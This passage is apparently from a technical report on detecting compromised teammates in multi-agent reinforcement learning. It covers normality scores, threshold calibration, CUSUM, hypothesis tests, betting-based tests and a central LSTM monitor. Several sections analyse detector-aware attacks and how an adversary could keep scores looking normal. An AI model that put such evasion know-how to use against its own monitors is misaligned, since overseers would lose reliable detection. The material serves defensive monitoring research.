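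Kazari and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that the log-likelihood ratio of classical sequential testing motivated the score. That ratio compares the probability of an observation under two explanations, here healthy behaviour and an attack. The detector has no model of the attack, so the score uses the probability of the most likely action in place of the observed action's probability under attack. As a result, no action can count as evidence that the target is healthy. If the observer knew that an adversary would choose uniformly among the five actions, the most likely action under the sharp forecast would add log(0.90/0.20), or +1.50, as evidence of health, whereas its normality score is 0.

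### The logarithm and other choices

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019), an earlier paper on testing whether an agent behaves as predicted, includes a score that averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm. Each step then contributes a number between 0 and 1. Under the sharp forecast, an action with probability 0.02 has a ratio of 0.022, and one with probability 0.0001 has a ratio of 0.0001. That difference has little effect on an average, but on the logarithmic scale the two actions score −3.81 and −9.10.

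The logarithm therefore gives a single very improbable action much more weight. This speeds up detection if the predictor is right about rare actions, but it heavily penalizes a healthy target if the predictor has underestimated the probability of an action the target takes. Kazari and colleagues chose the logarithm to simplify the computations. In their analysis of detector-aware attacks, they also assume that every action has at least some small probability $\epsilon$, which keeps the score bounded. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, no action can score below −6.9.

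Dividing by the maximum can give a wrong forecast a higher average score than the correct one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy propose, as a minimum requirement, that a score be highest on average when the forecast is correct. The raw log-probability meets this requirement, which is why it also works as a training objective. The ratio does not meet it. If a target behaves exactly as the sharp forecast predicts, that forecast gets an average ratio of 0.90, while a uniform forecast gets a ratio of 1 for every action. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe the ratio score as generally consistent in this sense, but the uniform forecast is a counterexample under the definition they print. Taking the logarithm of the ratio does not fix the problem. A network trained to maximise the normality score would learn to output uniform forecasts, so engineers have to train on the log-probability and use the ratio only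 for scoring. For the same reason, a good average score in clean episodes is not evidence that a categorical predictor is good.

Bunescu and Uduehi use the normality score with its sign reversed, which they call the "Mode ER gap", to measure how surprising a word is under a language model. They tested it and several other measures on jokes and metaphors. The raw log-probability predicted creative language at least as well as any measure of surprise, and combining it with measures of surprise gave the best predictions. For words, at least, the division in the normality score discards useful information. Kazari and colleagues don't compare the normality score with the raw log-probability, so it is unclear whether the same is true for teammates' actions.

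### What a healthy teammate scores on average

The average normality score of a healthy target at a given step is

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \sum_a p(a) \log p(a) - \log \max_a p(a) = -H(p) - \log \max_a p(a).$$

This average is −0.453 + 0.105, or about −0.35, under the sharp forecast and −1.604 + 1.427, or about −0.18, under the flat one. It is 0 when the forecast is either certain or uniform, and lowest in between. With five actions, it can fall to −0.72, when one action has a probability of about 0.58 and the others share the rest equally. With the 16 actions of the StarCraft battle MMM, it can fall to −1.38.

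For comparison, the average raw log-probability of a healthy target can fall to −1.61 with five actions and −2.77 with 16. The division roughly halves the influence of the situation but doesn't remove it. A healthy teammate that spends a long time in half-predictable situations will score worse than one whose behaviour is either obvious or impossible to guess. The standard deviation of a single score also differs, from 1.05 under the sharp forecast to 0.11 under the flat one, so a drop that would be routine under the sharp forecast can't occur under the flat one.

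One could remove the shift in the average by subtracting the expected log-probability from the log-probability. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1956, and Bunescu and Uduehi include his index in their comparison. With its sign reversed to match the normality score, the index is $\log p(a) + H(p)$, which averages 0 for a healthy target under every forecast. The action of probability 0.02 gets −3.46 under the sharp forecast, and the action of probability 0.18 gets −0.11 under the flat one. The most likely actions get +0.35 and +0.18, respectively. Kazari and colleagues don't test this version, and its standard deviation would still change from step to step.

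Standard tests of fit are also unsuitable when the forecast changes from step to step. Pearson's chi-square test, for example, compares how often each outcome occurred with how often one fixed distribution would produce it. Kazari and colleagues reject it for their detector because the predicted distribution depends on the state. Suppose the forecast gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in half of the steps and "right" a probability of 0.9 in the other half. A victim that always does the opposite of what the observer expects still goes left half of the time and right half of the time, so its counts match those of a healthy target. Its normality score, however, is −2.20 at every step, compared with a healthy average of −0.22.

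Comparing the action counts with an average of the changing forecasts doesn't help. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried this frequency score in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, drawing the agents' action probabilities at random for each step. In half of the interactions, the forecasts came from the wrong behaviour. The frequency score rarely detected this, because both the counts and the averaged forecasts became uniform over a long interaction. Tests that used the ratio score were highly accurate.

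### The Gaussian score

For continuous actions, the Gaussian detector uses the same formula with the predicted density $g$ in place of the probability. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean $\mu$, so the score compares the density at the action with the density at the mean. The factor $(2\pi)^{-d/2}\det(\Sigma)^{-1/2}$ appears in both and cancels:

$$z = \log \frac{g(a; \mu, \Sigma)}{g(\mu; \mu, \Sigma)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D^2.$$

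Here $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the action is from the mean in units of the predicted spread, accounting for correlations. In one dimension it is the number of standard deviations, $|a-\mu|/\sigma$. Kazari and colleagues use $D$ for the squared distance, so they write the score as $-D/2$. The two correlated joints in the previous section score −0.56 if they deviate together and −5 if they deviate in opposite directions.

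The division matters even more here than in the categorical case, because a density depends on the spread of the forecast and the units of the action. For one-dimensional forecasts with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, a healthy target that behaves exactly as predicted has average log-densities of +0.88 and −1.42, respectively. Its average normality score is −0.5 in both cases.

This is a general property. If the target's action really follows the predicted Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, whatever the forecast. To find the mean, Kazari and colleagues use the trace of a matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared distance is a single number and so equals its own trace, and the trace of a product stays the same if the last factor moves to the front. Therefore

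$$\mathbb{E}[z] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top\big]\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = -\tfrac{d}{2}.$$

The last step holds because $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, which has $d$ ones on its diagonal. The argument holds whenever the predicted mean and covariance are correct, even if the action is not Gaussian.

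The variance does require a Gaussian. Let $R$ be the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, so that $RR = \Sigma$, and let $x = R^{-1}(a-\mu)$. The entries of $x$ are then independent standard normal variables, and the squared distance is the sum of their squares:

$$D^2 = x^\top x = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2.$$

The square of a standard normal variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so $D^2$ has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $2d$. Multiplying by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ gives $z$ a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $2d/4 = d/2$.

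The change of variable also shows why the categorical score has no such constant. Shifting and rescaling turns any Gaussian forecast into the standard one. Categorical forecasts differ in shape, and no rescaling turns (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) into (0.24, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18, 0.18). Because the Gaussian score's average stays the same, an observer can use CUSUM to detect a shift away from that known value.

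### The check on clean episodes

As the previous section noted, the average scores that Kazari and colleagues measured in clean episodes were close to $-d/2$ in all four environments.

| Environment | Action dimensions | Expected mean | Measured average | Expected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 4 | −2 | −2.010 | 1.41 |
| Tag | 5 | −2.5 | −2.490 | 1.58 |
| World Comm (leader) | 9 | −4.5 | −4.441 | 2.12 |
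| Pistonball | 1 | −0.5 | −0.508 | 0.71 |

The largest absolute gap, in World Comm, is less than 3% of a standard deviation. Training encourages the right overall scale, but the detector also relies on the average being the same in every situation, and errors in different situations can cancel in the overall average. For example, if a healthy Multiwalker robot averaged −1 on flat ground and −3 on rough ground, and spent equal time on each, its overall average would be exactly −2, but a long stretch of rough ground would still look like an attack.

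Scores can also have the correct average but the wrong distribution. For example, if a healthy piston scores −0.25 in 99% of steps and −25.25 in the remaining 1%, its average is −0.5, as it should be, but its standard deviation is 2.5 instead of 0.71. In an episode of 125 steps, this piston would produce on average about one score of −25.25, which a true Gaussian would practically never generate. The spread can also be too small, as in the corridor example, where the healthy score never changes and its variance is therefore 0 instead of 0.5.

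The average also does not show whether the scores are independent over time, and Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. With independent scores, the average over a Multiwalker episode of 200 steps would have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores stayed the same for 20 steps at a time, the episode would contain only ten independent values, and the standard deviation would be 0.45. The averages of healthy episodes would then differ much more from −2 by chance, even if the average over many episodes were exactly −2. A stricter check would also compare the measured variance with $d/2$, and the average score for narrow forecasts with the average for wide ones.

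### Scores that are too high

An action at the predicted mean gets the highest possible score, 0, but a healthy target rarely scores close to 0 when the action has several dimensions. If the Gaussian forecast is right, a Multiwalker robot scores above −0.1 in fewer than 0.5% of steps. A robot that scored that high step after step would be more predictable than the forecast implies.

A healthy target's actions vary because its policy may be random and because it responds to things the observer can't see. A victim that stopped responding to its own sensors and repeated an average movement could lose both kinds of variation. Each action would look ordinary, but together they would vary less than a working teammate's. The same would be true of an adversary that stayed close to the predicted mean to look normal. The 2025 detector therefore treats an average of $-d/2$, not 0, as the most normal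 and checks for deviations in both directions.

A two-sided test could also flag the frozen target in the corridor, which scores 0 instead of a healthy target's −0.5, if the forecast stayed equally divided for long enough.

A score above the expected value is weaker evidence of an anomaly when the action has fewer dimensions. A target that always takes the predicted mean exceeds the expected score by $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations at each step, which is 2.1 for the World Comm leader but only 0.7 for a piston. A healthy piston scores above −0.1 in about 35% of steps, so the observer needs many steps to tell it from one that is too regular. The 2023 detector flags a target only when the average score falls below the threshold, so a victim that always takes the most likely action gets a perfect score and is not flagged.

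## Setting the threshold and accumulating evidence over time

A single low score is weak evidence that a teammate is behaving abnormally. Under the sharp forecast in the previous section, a healthy target takes one of the four unlikely actions in a tenth of its steps and scores −3.1 or lower each time. An observer therefore has to combine the scores from many steps before it flags a teammate. The 2023 detector averages them, and the 2025 detector keeps a running total.

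### The windowed average

Kazari and colleagues average the scores of the last $w$ steps, where $w$ is the window. When fewer than $w$ steps have passed, the average covers all the steps so far:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{\min(t, w)} \sum_{l=\max(1,\,t-w+1)}^{t} z_l.$$

Here $z_l$ is the target's normality score at step $l$. The observer flags the target if $c_t$ falls below the threshold $\beta$ at any step. With an infinite window, $c_t$ is the average score from the start of the episode to step $t$. Kazari and colleagues used this version for their main results.

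A single crossing of the threshold raises the alarm, so whether an episode is flagged depends only on the lowest value that $c_t$ reaches. For a healthy target whose $c_t$ averages −0.35, it will dip below −0.4 at some point in most long episodes, so the threshold has to be well below the healthy average.

### Calibrating the threshold on clean episodes

Engineers can set the threshold without any examples of attacks. They run the trained team through many clean episodes and record the lowest $c_t$ in each. For a false positive rate of 1%, they place the threshold so that 1% of these values fall below it. If there are several observers, they record the lowest value across all of them. The clean episodes should be separate from the predictor's training data, because a network usually predicts its training data slightly better than new data, and a threshold set on those scores would cause extra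 false alarms.

Only a few clean episodes determine the threshold. In 2023, Kazari and colleagues evaluated 400 episodes for each attack. In a clean set of that size, 1% is four episodes, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate goes just above the fourth-lowest value. If engineers repeated this calibration many times with fresh episodes, the true false positive rate would be between about 0.3% and 2.2% in 95% of the repetitions. The 2025 evaluation used 500 clean episodes, so five of them set the threshold, and the range is still 0.3% to 2.0%. With 10,000 clean episodes, it would shrink to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Each 2023 predictor was trained on twice that many episodes, so collecting 10,000 is practical in a simulator but perhaps not with real robots.

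An AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds on the same evaluation episodes, but engineers must choose one threshold before deployment. Kazari and colleagues report detection time at a false positive rate of 1%, using a threshold found from the evaluation itself. In deployment, the false positive rate on new episodes will differ somewhat from the rate on the calibration episodes. A fairer test would set the threshold on one set of clean episodes and count false alarms on another. Even if the false positive rate stays at 1%, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare.

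### How long the window should be

Suppose a healthy target scores −0.3 at every step for 50 steps. An attack then begins, the score drops to −3, and the threshold is −1. After $n$ steps of the attack, the whole-episode average is

$$\frac{50 \times (-0.3) + n \times (-3)}{50 + n},$$

which falls below −1 once $n$ exceeds 17.5. The observer therefore needs 18 steps. With a window of 10, the average after $n$ attack steps is $[(10-n)(-0.3) + n(-3)]/10$, and three steps are enough.

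The delay of the whole-episode average grows in proportion to the clean period before the attack, and would be 36 steps after 100 clean steps. If the attack began at the first step, both versions would raise the alarm immediately. Attacks in the basic 2023 experiments start at the first step, which is the most favourable case for an infinite window. Kazari and colleagues also ran variants where the attack starts at a random point in the first half of the episode.

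The example favours the short window because its scores never vary. Real scores vary, and the average of a few varies more than the average of many. With a window of one step, the observer compares each score with the threshold separately. Under the sharp forecast, the least likely action has a probability of 0.01 and scores −4.50. A healthy target has a 78% chance of taking that action at least once in 150 steps. To keep false alarms at 1%, engineers would have to lower the threshold to −4.50, and then no action could trigger an alarm.

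Longer windows allow a higher threshold. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of their average under the sharp forecast is 0.33 for 10 scores and 0.11 for 100. A threshold three standard deviations below the healthy average would be about −1.35 for the 10-score window and −0.66 for the 100-score window. The part-time victim from the previous section averages −1.22, so its windowed average would eventually fall below −0.66 reliably, but below −1.35 only in its worse stretches. Short windows are therefore better suited to large, sudden drops in the score, and long windows to small, lasting ones.

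Kazari and colleagues measured this trade-off in the StarCraft battle MMM at a false positive rate of 1%. With short windows, they had to use a low threshold, which made detection slow. They conclude that the window should be long enough for quick detection at a reasonably low false positive rate.

When attacks started at a random time, the action attack took longer to detect because normal steps in the average diluted its large drop in the score. A detector-aware attack, which lowers the score only slightly, took less time to detect. Kazari and colleagues explain that the score in MMM is highest at the beginning of an episode, so an attack that starts later begins from a lower score.

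### CUSUM

Ideally, the window would begin exactly when the attack does. The observer doesn't know when that is, but CUSUM comes close to this by restarting whenever the evidence so far favours a healthy target. Kazari and colleagues use it in the 2025 detector, where a healthy score has a known mean $m = -d/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$. The observer keeps two running totals for each target, both starting at zero:

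$$c^{+}_t = \max\left\{0,\; c^{+}_{t-1} + \frac{z_t - m}{\sigma} - k\right\},$$

$$c^{-}_t = \max\left\{0,\; c^{-}_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - k\right\}.$$

The first total grows when scores are higher than expected, and the second when they are lower. The observer subtracts the slack, a constant $k$, at every step so that small deviations don't accumulate. (The paper writes the slack as $w$, but this report uses $w$ for the window.) The observer flags the target when either total exceeds its own threshold.

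Take a Multiwalker robot, for which $d = 4$, $m = -2$ and $\sigma = 1.41$. Let the slack be 0.5 and both thresholds 5. If an attack lowers the score to −6, each step adds $(-2 + 6)/1.41 - 0.5 = 2.33$ to the lower total:

| Attack step | Score | Lower total | Upper total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 2.33 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 4.66 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 6.98 (alarm) | 0 |

If the robot had instead returned to its expected score of −2 after the second step, the lower total would have fallen by 0.5 per step and reached zero ten steps later. Neither total can go below zero, so a long clean period can't delay a later alarm. If both totals are at zero when the attack begins, the alarm comes at the third attack step, whether the attack begins at step 1 or step 151.

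Written without the recursion, the lower total is the largest sum over all possible starting points $s$:

$$c^{-}_t = \max\left\{0,\; \max_{1 \le s \le t} \sum_{l=s}^{t} \left(\frac{m - z_l}{\sigma} - k\right)\right\}.$$

CUSUM thus tests every possible start of the attack at once, but the observer has to store only one number per total.

A robot that always takes the predicted mean action gets a score of 0 and adds 0.91 to the upper total at each step, so it triggers an alarm after six steps. Since no score can be above 0, one step can add at most $\sqrt{d/2} - k$ to this total. For a piston, $\sqrt{d/2}$ is 0.71, so a slack of 0.75, the value used in Tag, would keep the upper total at zero and disable the test for excessive regularity.

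The threshold of 5 is for illustration only. Even if the Gaussian forecast is exactly right, a healthy Multiwalker robot will produce a score low enough to cross the threshold on its own in about 11% of 200-step episodes, and accumulated smaller deviations would cause more alarms. Engineers can calibrate CUSUM thresholds on clean episodes as before, by recording the highest value of each total. They must then divide the permitted false alarms between the two totals. If each gets half of a 1% rate, only two or three of 500 clean episodes determine each threshold.

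### Choosing the slack

The slack determines which deviations accumulate. If an attack shifts the average score by $\delta$ standard deviations, the total grows by $\delta - k$ per step on average, so the observer may never notice a shift smaller than the slack. Classical theory gives a rule for normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1. If their mean rises from 0 to $\delta$, the log of the likelihood ratio for a measurement $x$ is

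$$\log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \delta\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the densities before and after the change. The best slack is therefore half the shift that the engineers want to detect. The Gaussian score itself doesn't follow a normal distribution, so here the rule is only a guide.

Kazari and colleagues tried three slack values in each environment and used the middle value in each row for their main results.

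| Environment | Slack | AUC, action attack | AUC, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.79 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Tag | 0 / 0.75 / 1.5 | 0.96 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.86 |
| World Comm | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.56 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
| Pistonball | 0 / 0.05 / 0.4 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

Multiwalker is the most sensitive to the slack. Without slack, a healthy target's totals behave like a random walk, and their typical size after $n$ independent steps is about $\sqrt{n}$. That is 14 after a 200-step Multiwalker episode and 5 after a 25-step Tag episode, which probably explains why removing the slack does more harm in Multiwalker. With a slack of 1, detection of random actions in Multiwalker falls almost to chance. This would be consistent with a shift of between 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, which would accumulate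 at a slack of 0.5 but not at 1.

Clean episodes are enough to set the threshold, but the right slack also depends on how large a shift an attack will cause. The middle slack value was best or tied for best in 17 of the 20 combinations of environment and attack that Kazari and colleagues tested. If they chose it for its performance against these same attacks, their main results are slightly too favourable, because engineers facing an unknown attack could not tune the slack this way.

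### CUSUM against the window

The section on predictors compared CUSUM with the windowed average only for random actions. Kazari and colleagues found that CUSUM had the higher AUC in 16 of all 20 combinations of environment and attack. Its advantage was largest against random actions, where it averaged 0.16, and was at most 0.03 against the action attack. The windowed average did better in the other four combinations, which were the gradient-based attack in Multiwalker and Pistonball and one detector-aware attack in each of Multiwalker and World Comm. The largest of these four differences was in World Comm, where the windowed average had an AUC of 0.97 and CUSUM had 0.91.

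The first steps of an episode may explain much of CUSUM's advantage. At step 1, the average is a single score. In Multiwalker, a healthy target's first score is below −6.6 in 1% of episodes if the forecast is right. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must then be −6.6 or lower, however long the window is. An attack that lowered every score to −6 would never raise an alarm, although CUSUM detected that attack in three steps in the example. Random actions cause a modest but lasting shift, which this threshold would miss. Ignoring the average until the window is full would avoid the problem, but the observer could not raise an alarm during those steps. The problem is probably smaller in StarCraft, where healthy scores start high.

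### What the optimality theory assumes

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is optimal in a precise sense. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) set out the theory, known as quickest change detection, in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*. Measurements are independent draws from a known distribution $f_0$ until an unknown time $\nu$, and independent draws from another known distribution $f_1$ from then on. The detector must run for at least $\gamma$ steps on average before it raises a false alarm. Among all detectors that meet this condition, CUSUM applied to the log of the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$ has the smallest average delay in the worst case. For large $\gamma$, the delay is approximately

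$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D_{KL}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.5, for example, allowing one false alarm in 10,000 steps gives a delay of about 18 steps. Allowing only one in 100,000 raises the delay to about 23 steps, so cutting false alarms tenfold adds only about five steps.

The 2025 detector doesn't meet these conditions. It has no model of the attack, so it can't compute the likelihood ratio. Its scores also depend on one another in ways that Kazari and colleagues consider too complex for them to derive an optimal rule, and they justify CUSUM by its results instead.

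The scores are dependent partly because the observer can't see everything. If a robot is stepping over an obstacle the observer can't see, its actions may differ from the forecast in the same way for several steps, producing several low scores in a row. A predictor that also used the target's earlier actions could correct these errors. If its Gaussian forecasts were then exactly right, the scores would be independent, because each would have the same distribution regardless of what had happened before.

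Runs of low scores make any threshold derived from the theory unreliable. They affect a threshold less if engineers calibrate it on whole clean episodes, because the recorded maxima already include their effect. The detector then keeps its false positive rate but is no longer guaranteed to be as fast as any other test.

### A case where the theory applies

The work on correlated equilibria studies a problem in which independence does hold. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends one action to each player. No player can gain by ignoring the advice if the others follow it. The mediator could be, for example, a map service that recommends routes to drivers. An adversary takes over the mediator and changes the distribution. One player tries to detect the change from her payoffs, each of which comes from a fresh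 draw.

The adversary wants to cause a certain average loss while changing the distribution of payoffs as little as possible. If $\pi(u)$ is the normal probability of payoff $u$, the best choice has the form

$$\tau_\theta(u) = \frac{\pi(u)\,e^{-\theta u}}{\sum_{m} \pi(m)\,e^{-\theta m}},$$

where a larger $\theta$ does more damage. Suppose the payoffs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. With $\theta = 1$, their probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to 0.42. The divergence from the normal distribution is 0.27. An adversary could cause the same loss by leaving the probability of 1 unchanged and moving probability from 2 to 0, but the divergence would then be 0.30. With one false alarm allowed in 10,000 steps, the formula gives delays of about 35 and 31 steps, respectively.

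Because the player doesn't know $\theta$, she uses a generalized CUSUM that covers the whole family of such attacks. Kazari and colleagues prove that this test is asymptotically optimal for detecting them. In simulations on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, it limited the loss an adversary could cause.

This test monitors a player's own payoffs under a known distribution and doesn't predict another agent's actions. Actions in this problem don't affect the next state. Kazari and colleagues present it as a special case of the multi-agent problem and a possible first step towards a general theory. In a StarCraft battle, the target's actions affect the situation it faces next, so the assumptions of a fixed distribution and independent draws don't hold.

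### Testing a hypothesis about behaviour

A threshold on a raw score is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the score, as Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) object in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy developed a test that replaces the threshold with a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is correct. Here the hypothesis is a complete description of how another agent chooses its actions.

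At each step, the observer draws imaginary actions from the hypothesis. Over time these form one reference sequence $\hat{a}$ and $N$ further sequences $\tilde{a}$, alongside the agent's real sequence $a$. The test statistic averages the difference between the scores of the real and reference sequences:

$$T(a, \hat{a}) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \big[z(a^{\tau}) - z(\hat{a}^{\tau})\big],$$

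where $z(a^{\tau})$ is the score of the first $\tau$ actions. The observer computes the same statistic for each of the $N$ further sequences. Their values show how much $T$ varies when the hypothesis is correct.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three score functions, separately and in combination. Two of them are the ratio score and the frequency score described in the previous section. The third compares the probability of the action taken with that of an action drawn from the forecast:

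$$z_2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p}\,\big|p(a) - p(b)\big|,$$

averaged over steps. Under the sharp forecast, the most likely action gets 0.91 and the action with a probability of 0.02 gets 0.21. When the test combines several functions, it averages their differences with equal weights. All the functions have to be bounded, so the normality score could take part only if every action had some minimum probability.

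For long sequences, the distribution of $T$ approaches a normal distribution, but early in the interaction it can be lopsided. The observer therefore fits a skew-normal distribution, which has an extra parameter that allows it to be lopsided, to the $N$ simulated values. Its tail areas are awkward to compute, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy approximate the p-value by dividing the fitted density $f$ at the observed $T$ by the maximum of $f$. They reject the hypothesis when the result is below 0.01.

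With a threshold of 0.01 on the density ratio, the probability of a false rejection at any single step is 0.24% for a normal distribution, because the ratio drops below 0.01 only beyond 3.03 standard deviations from the centre. The test is therefore about four times stricter at each step than its nominal level of 1% suggests.

In the simulations with random behaviour, 50 imaginary sequences were enough even with 20 possible actions. Accuracy rose by up to 10% as the number of sequences $N$ increased from 10 to 50, and hardly at all from 50 to 100. A step took less than a millisecond on average, or less than ten milliseconds when the observer refitted the distribution.

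Agents that react to one another were harder to test. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 two-player games and three kinds of adaptive agent, including evolved decision trees and neural networks. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but gave mixed results on wrong ones. A decision tree may differ from the hypothesis only in branches that the observer's own actions never reach, so the data don't show the error. When the observer acted at random, it reached more branches and the test improved considerably, especially for decision trees. An observer in a trained team has the same limitation because it can check the target only in situations that the team reaches, and acting at random to explore others would harm the team.

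### Testing again at every step

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recompute the p-value as the interaction continues, without correcting for the number of tests. They measure accuracy as the share of time steps at which the decision was correct, so a run with a few brief false rejections still counts as nearly perfect. But if an observer acts on the first alarm, a single false rejection is enough to remove a teammate wrongly. Across 100 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false rejection, the chance of at least one is 63%. Successive tests on a growing record share most of their data, so the true probability rises more slowly, but it keeps rising for as long as the interaction lasts. In *Betting on Equilibrium*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) liken the repeated use of fixed-sample tests on growing data to "sequential p-hacking".

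A second obstacle to using this test with a trained predictor is that the predictor is never exactly right, so with enough data a sensitive test will reject it even if the target is healthy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoided this problem because they supplied the hypotheses themselves, and the correct ones matched the agent's behaviour exactly. They also leave open the case in which the other agent acts on information that the observer can't derive from its own history, which is the usual case for a detector.

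Still, simulating actions from the forecasts could help the categorical detector, whose average score for a healthy agent changes with the situation. An observer could compare the target's average score with the scores of actions sampled from the same forecasts, which would account for a long stretch of situations where actions are only partly predictable. The 2023 detector uses a fixed threshold and does not make this adjustment.

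### Betting against the forecast

Gauthier and colleagues designed their tests to remain valid however often an observer looks at the result. The test closest to teammate monitoring compares an agent's known policy $\pi$ with a suspected alternative $\pi^{(1)}$. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the known policy. After each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the wealth is multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

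$$M_t = \prod_{l=1}^{t} \frac{\pi^{(1)}(a_l \mid s_l)}{\pi(a_l \mid s_l)}.$$

If the agent really follows $\pi$, the expected value of each factor is 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler making fair bets can't have more than a $1/b$ chance of ever reaching a wealth of $b$. Otherwise, stopping at $b$ would give an expected wealth above 1. Therefore

$$P\left(\sup_{t \ge 0} M_t \ge b\right) \le \frac{1}{b}.$$

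The bound covers the entire interaction, however long it lasts and whenever the observer stops. With a threshold of $b = 100$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm about a single agent is at most 1%. For a team of $n$ agents, Gauthier and colleagues set the threshold to $n/\alpha$, which limits the probability of any false alarm to $\alpha$.

Suppose the known policy is the sharp forecast and the alternative is to pick one of the five actions at random. The most likely action multiplies the wealth by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. An action with a probability of 0.02 multiplies it by 10, so two in a row at the start raise an alarm. If the agent acts at random from the first step, the bound that Gauthier and colleagues prove gives an average time to an alarm of at most 5.2 steps.

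However, the wealth shrinks while the agent is healthy. In this example, its logarithm falls by an average of 1.16 per step, so if an attack begins after 50 healthy steps, the wealth takes about 43 more steps to reach 100. Healthy steps also delay detection with the whole-episode average. CUSUM avoids this delay because its statistic never falls below zero, but a CUSUM detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Restarting the bets at each episode is a compromise. It keeps the false positive rate per episode at or below 1% without calibration, but healthy steps still delay detection later in the same episode.

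The observer also has to choose an alternative to bet on. If it doesn't know how an attacked agent would behave, it can spread its bets over many alternatives and average the resulting wealth, and the bound still holds. Gauthier and colleagues tried this in a predator-prey game on a 10-by-10 grid, where a predator that normally wandered at random chased its prey with some unknown probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as the theory predicts, so an agent that deviates half as often takes about four times as long to detect. They found the same relation in a small football game with a single known alternative. A separate test in the same paper checks whether players in a repeated game could have earned more by acting differently. It requires the payoffs of actions they didn't take, but not their policies.

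Gauthier and colleagues ran these experiments with known policies and list the need for them as a limitation. With a learned predictor in place of $\pi$, the bets are fair only if its forecasts are exactly right given the full history, including the target's earlier actions. If a healthy target takes the least likely action in 5% of steps instead of the predicted 1%, and the most likely one in 86% instead of 90%, the expected factor rises from 1 to 1.79 and the 1% guarantee no longer holds. Rare actions cause the most trouble because the observer divides by their predicted probabilities, which are also the hardest to learn from limited clean episodes. Engineers could still use the gambler's wealth as a score, but they would have to calibrate its threshold on clean episodes as well.

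## Running the detector on each agent without a central observer

The discussion so far covers one observer judging one target. In a team, engineers must also decide which agents run the detector, which teammates each one checks, and what to do when their verdicts conflict. A central monitor that receives every agent's data avoids such conflicts because it produces only one verdict.

### A central monitor

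*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor of this kind. It uses two types of LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network similar to the GRU. The binary LSTM classifies each data point, which consists of all agents' observations and actions at the current step and the previous three, as normal or anomalous. A human checks the anomalous data points, and the normal ones go to the predictive LSTM, which has a separate model for each agent. Each model uses the recent states and the whole team's recent actions to estimate the probability of every action available to its agent.

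The predictive stage accepts an action if its predicted probability is above a cut-off. Lischke and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.10 in environments with five actions and at 0.05 in StarCraft, which has nine. Both values are about half the probability a uniform forecast would give each action. The stage accepts a data point only if it accepts every agent's action.

Like the raw log-probability, a fixed cut-off ignores how sharp the forecast is. Under the sharp forecast used in earlier sections (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), a healthy agent takes an action with probability below 0.10 in a tenth of its steps. If three healthy agents had forecasts like this and acted independently, 27% of clean data points would fail. Under the flat forecast, where every action has a probability of at least 0.18, no data point could fail. The monitor also checks each data point separately, so one unlikely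 action is enough to flag it.

The binary LSTM needs labelled examples of attacks. Lischke and colleagues produced these by attacking the team themselves, and trained the LSTM on data that was about half normal and half anomalous. A classifier trained this way may miss attacks that look different from its examples. Kazari and colleagues instead train their predictors only on clean episodes.

The tests covered three environments: cooperative navigation with three agents, the StarCraft battle 3m, and physical deception, in which two agents try to keep an opponent from learning which of two landmarks is their target. The attacker controlled one agent and chose actions to push that agent's teammates away from their usual behaviour. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the agents' networks and black-box otherwise. The attack rate is the share of the episode when the attack is active. Each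 table cell gives precision (the share of flagged data points that were anomalous), followed by recall (the share of anomalous data points that the monitor flagged).

| Environment | Attacker | 25% attack rate | 50% | 75% | 100% |
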